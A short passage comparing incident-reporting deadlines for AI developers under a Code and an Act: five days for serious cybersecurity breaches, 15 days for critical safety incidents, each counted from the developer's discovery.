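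Both texts also require developers to report serious incidents. The Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The Act generally allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, counted from when the developer discovers it. The deadline therefore hasn't started for a developer that hasn't recognised its own agents in someone else's logs.
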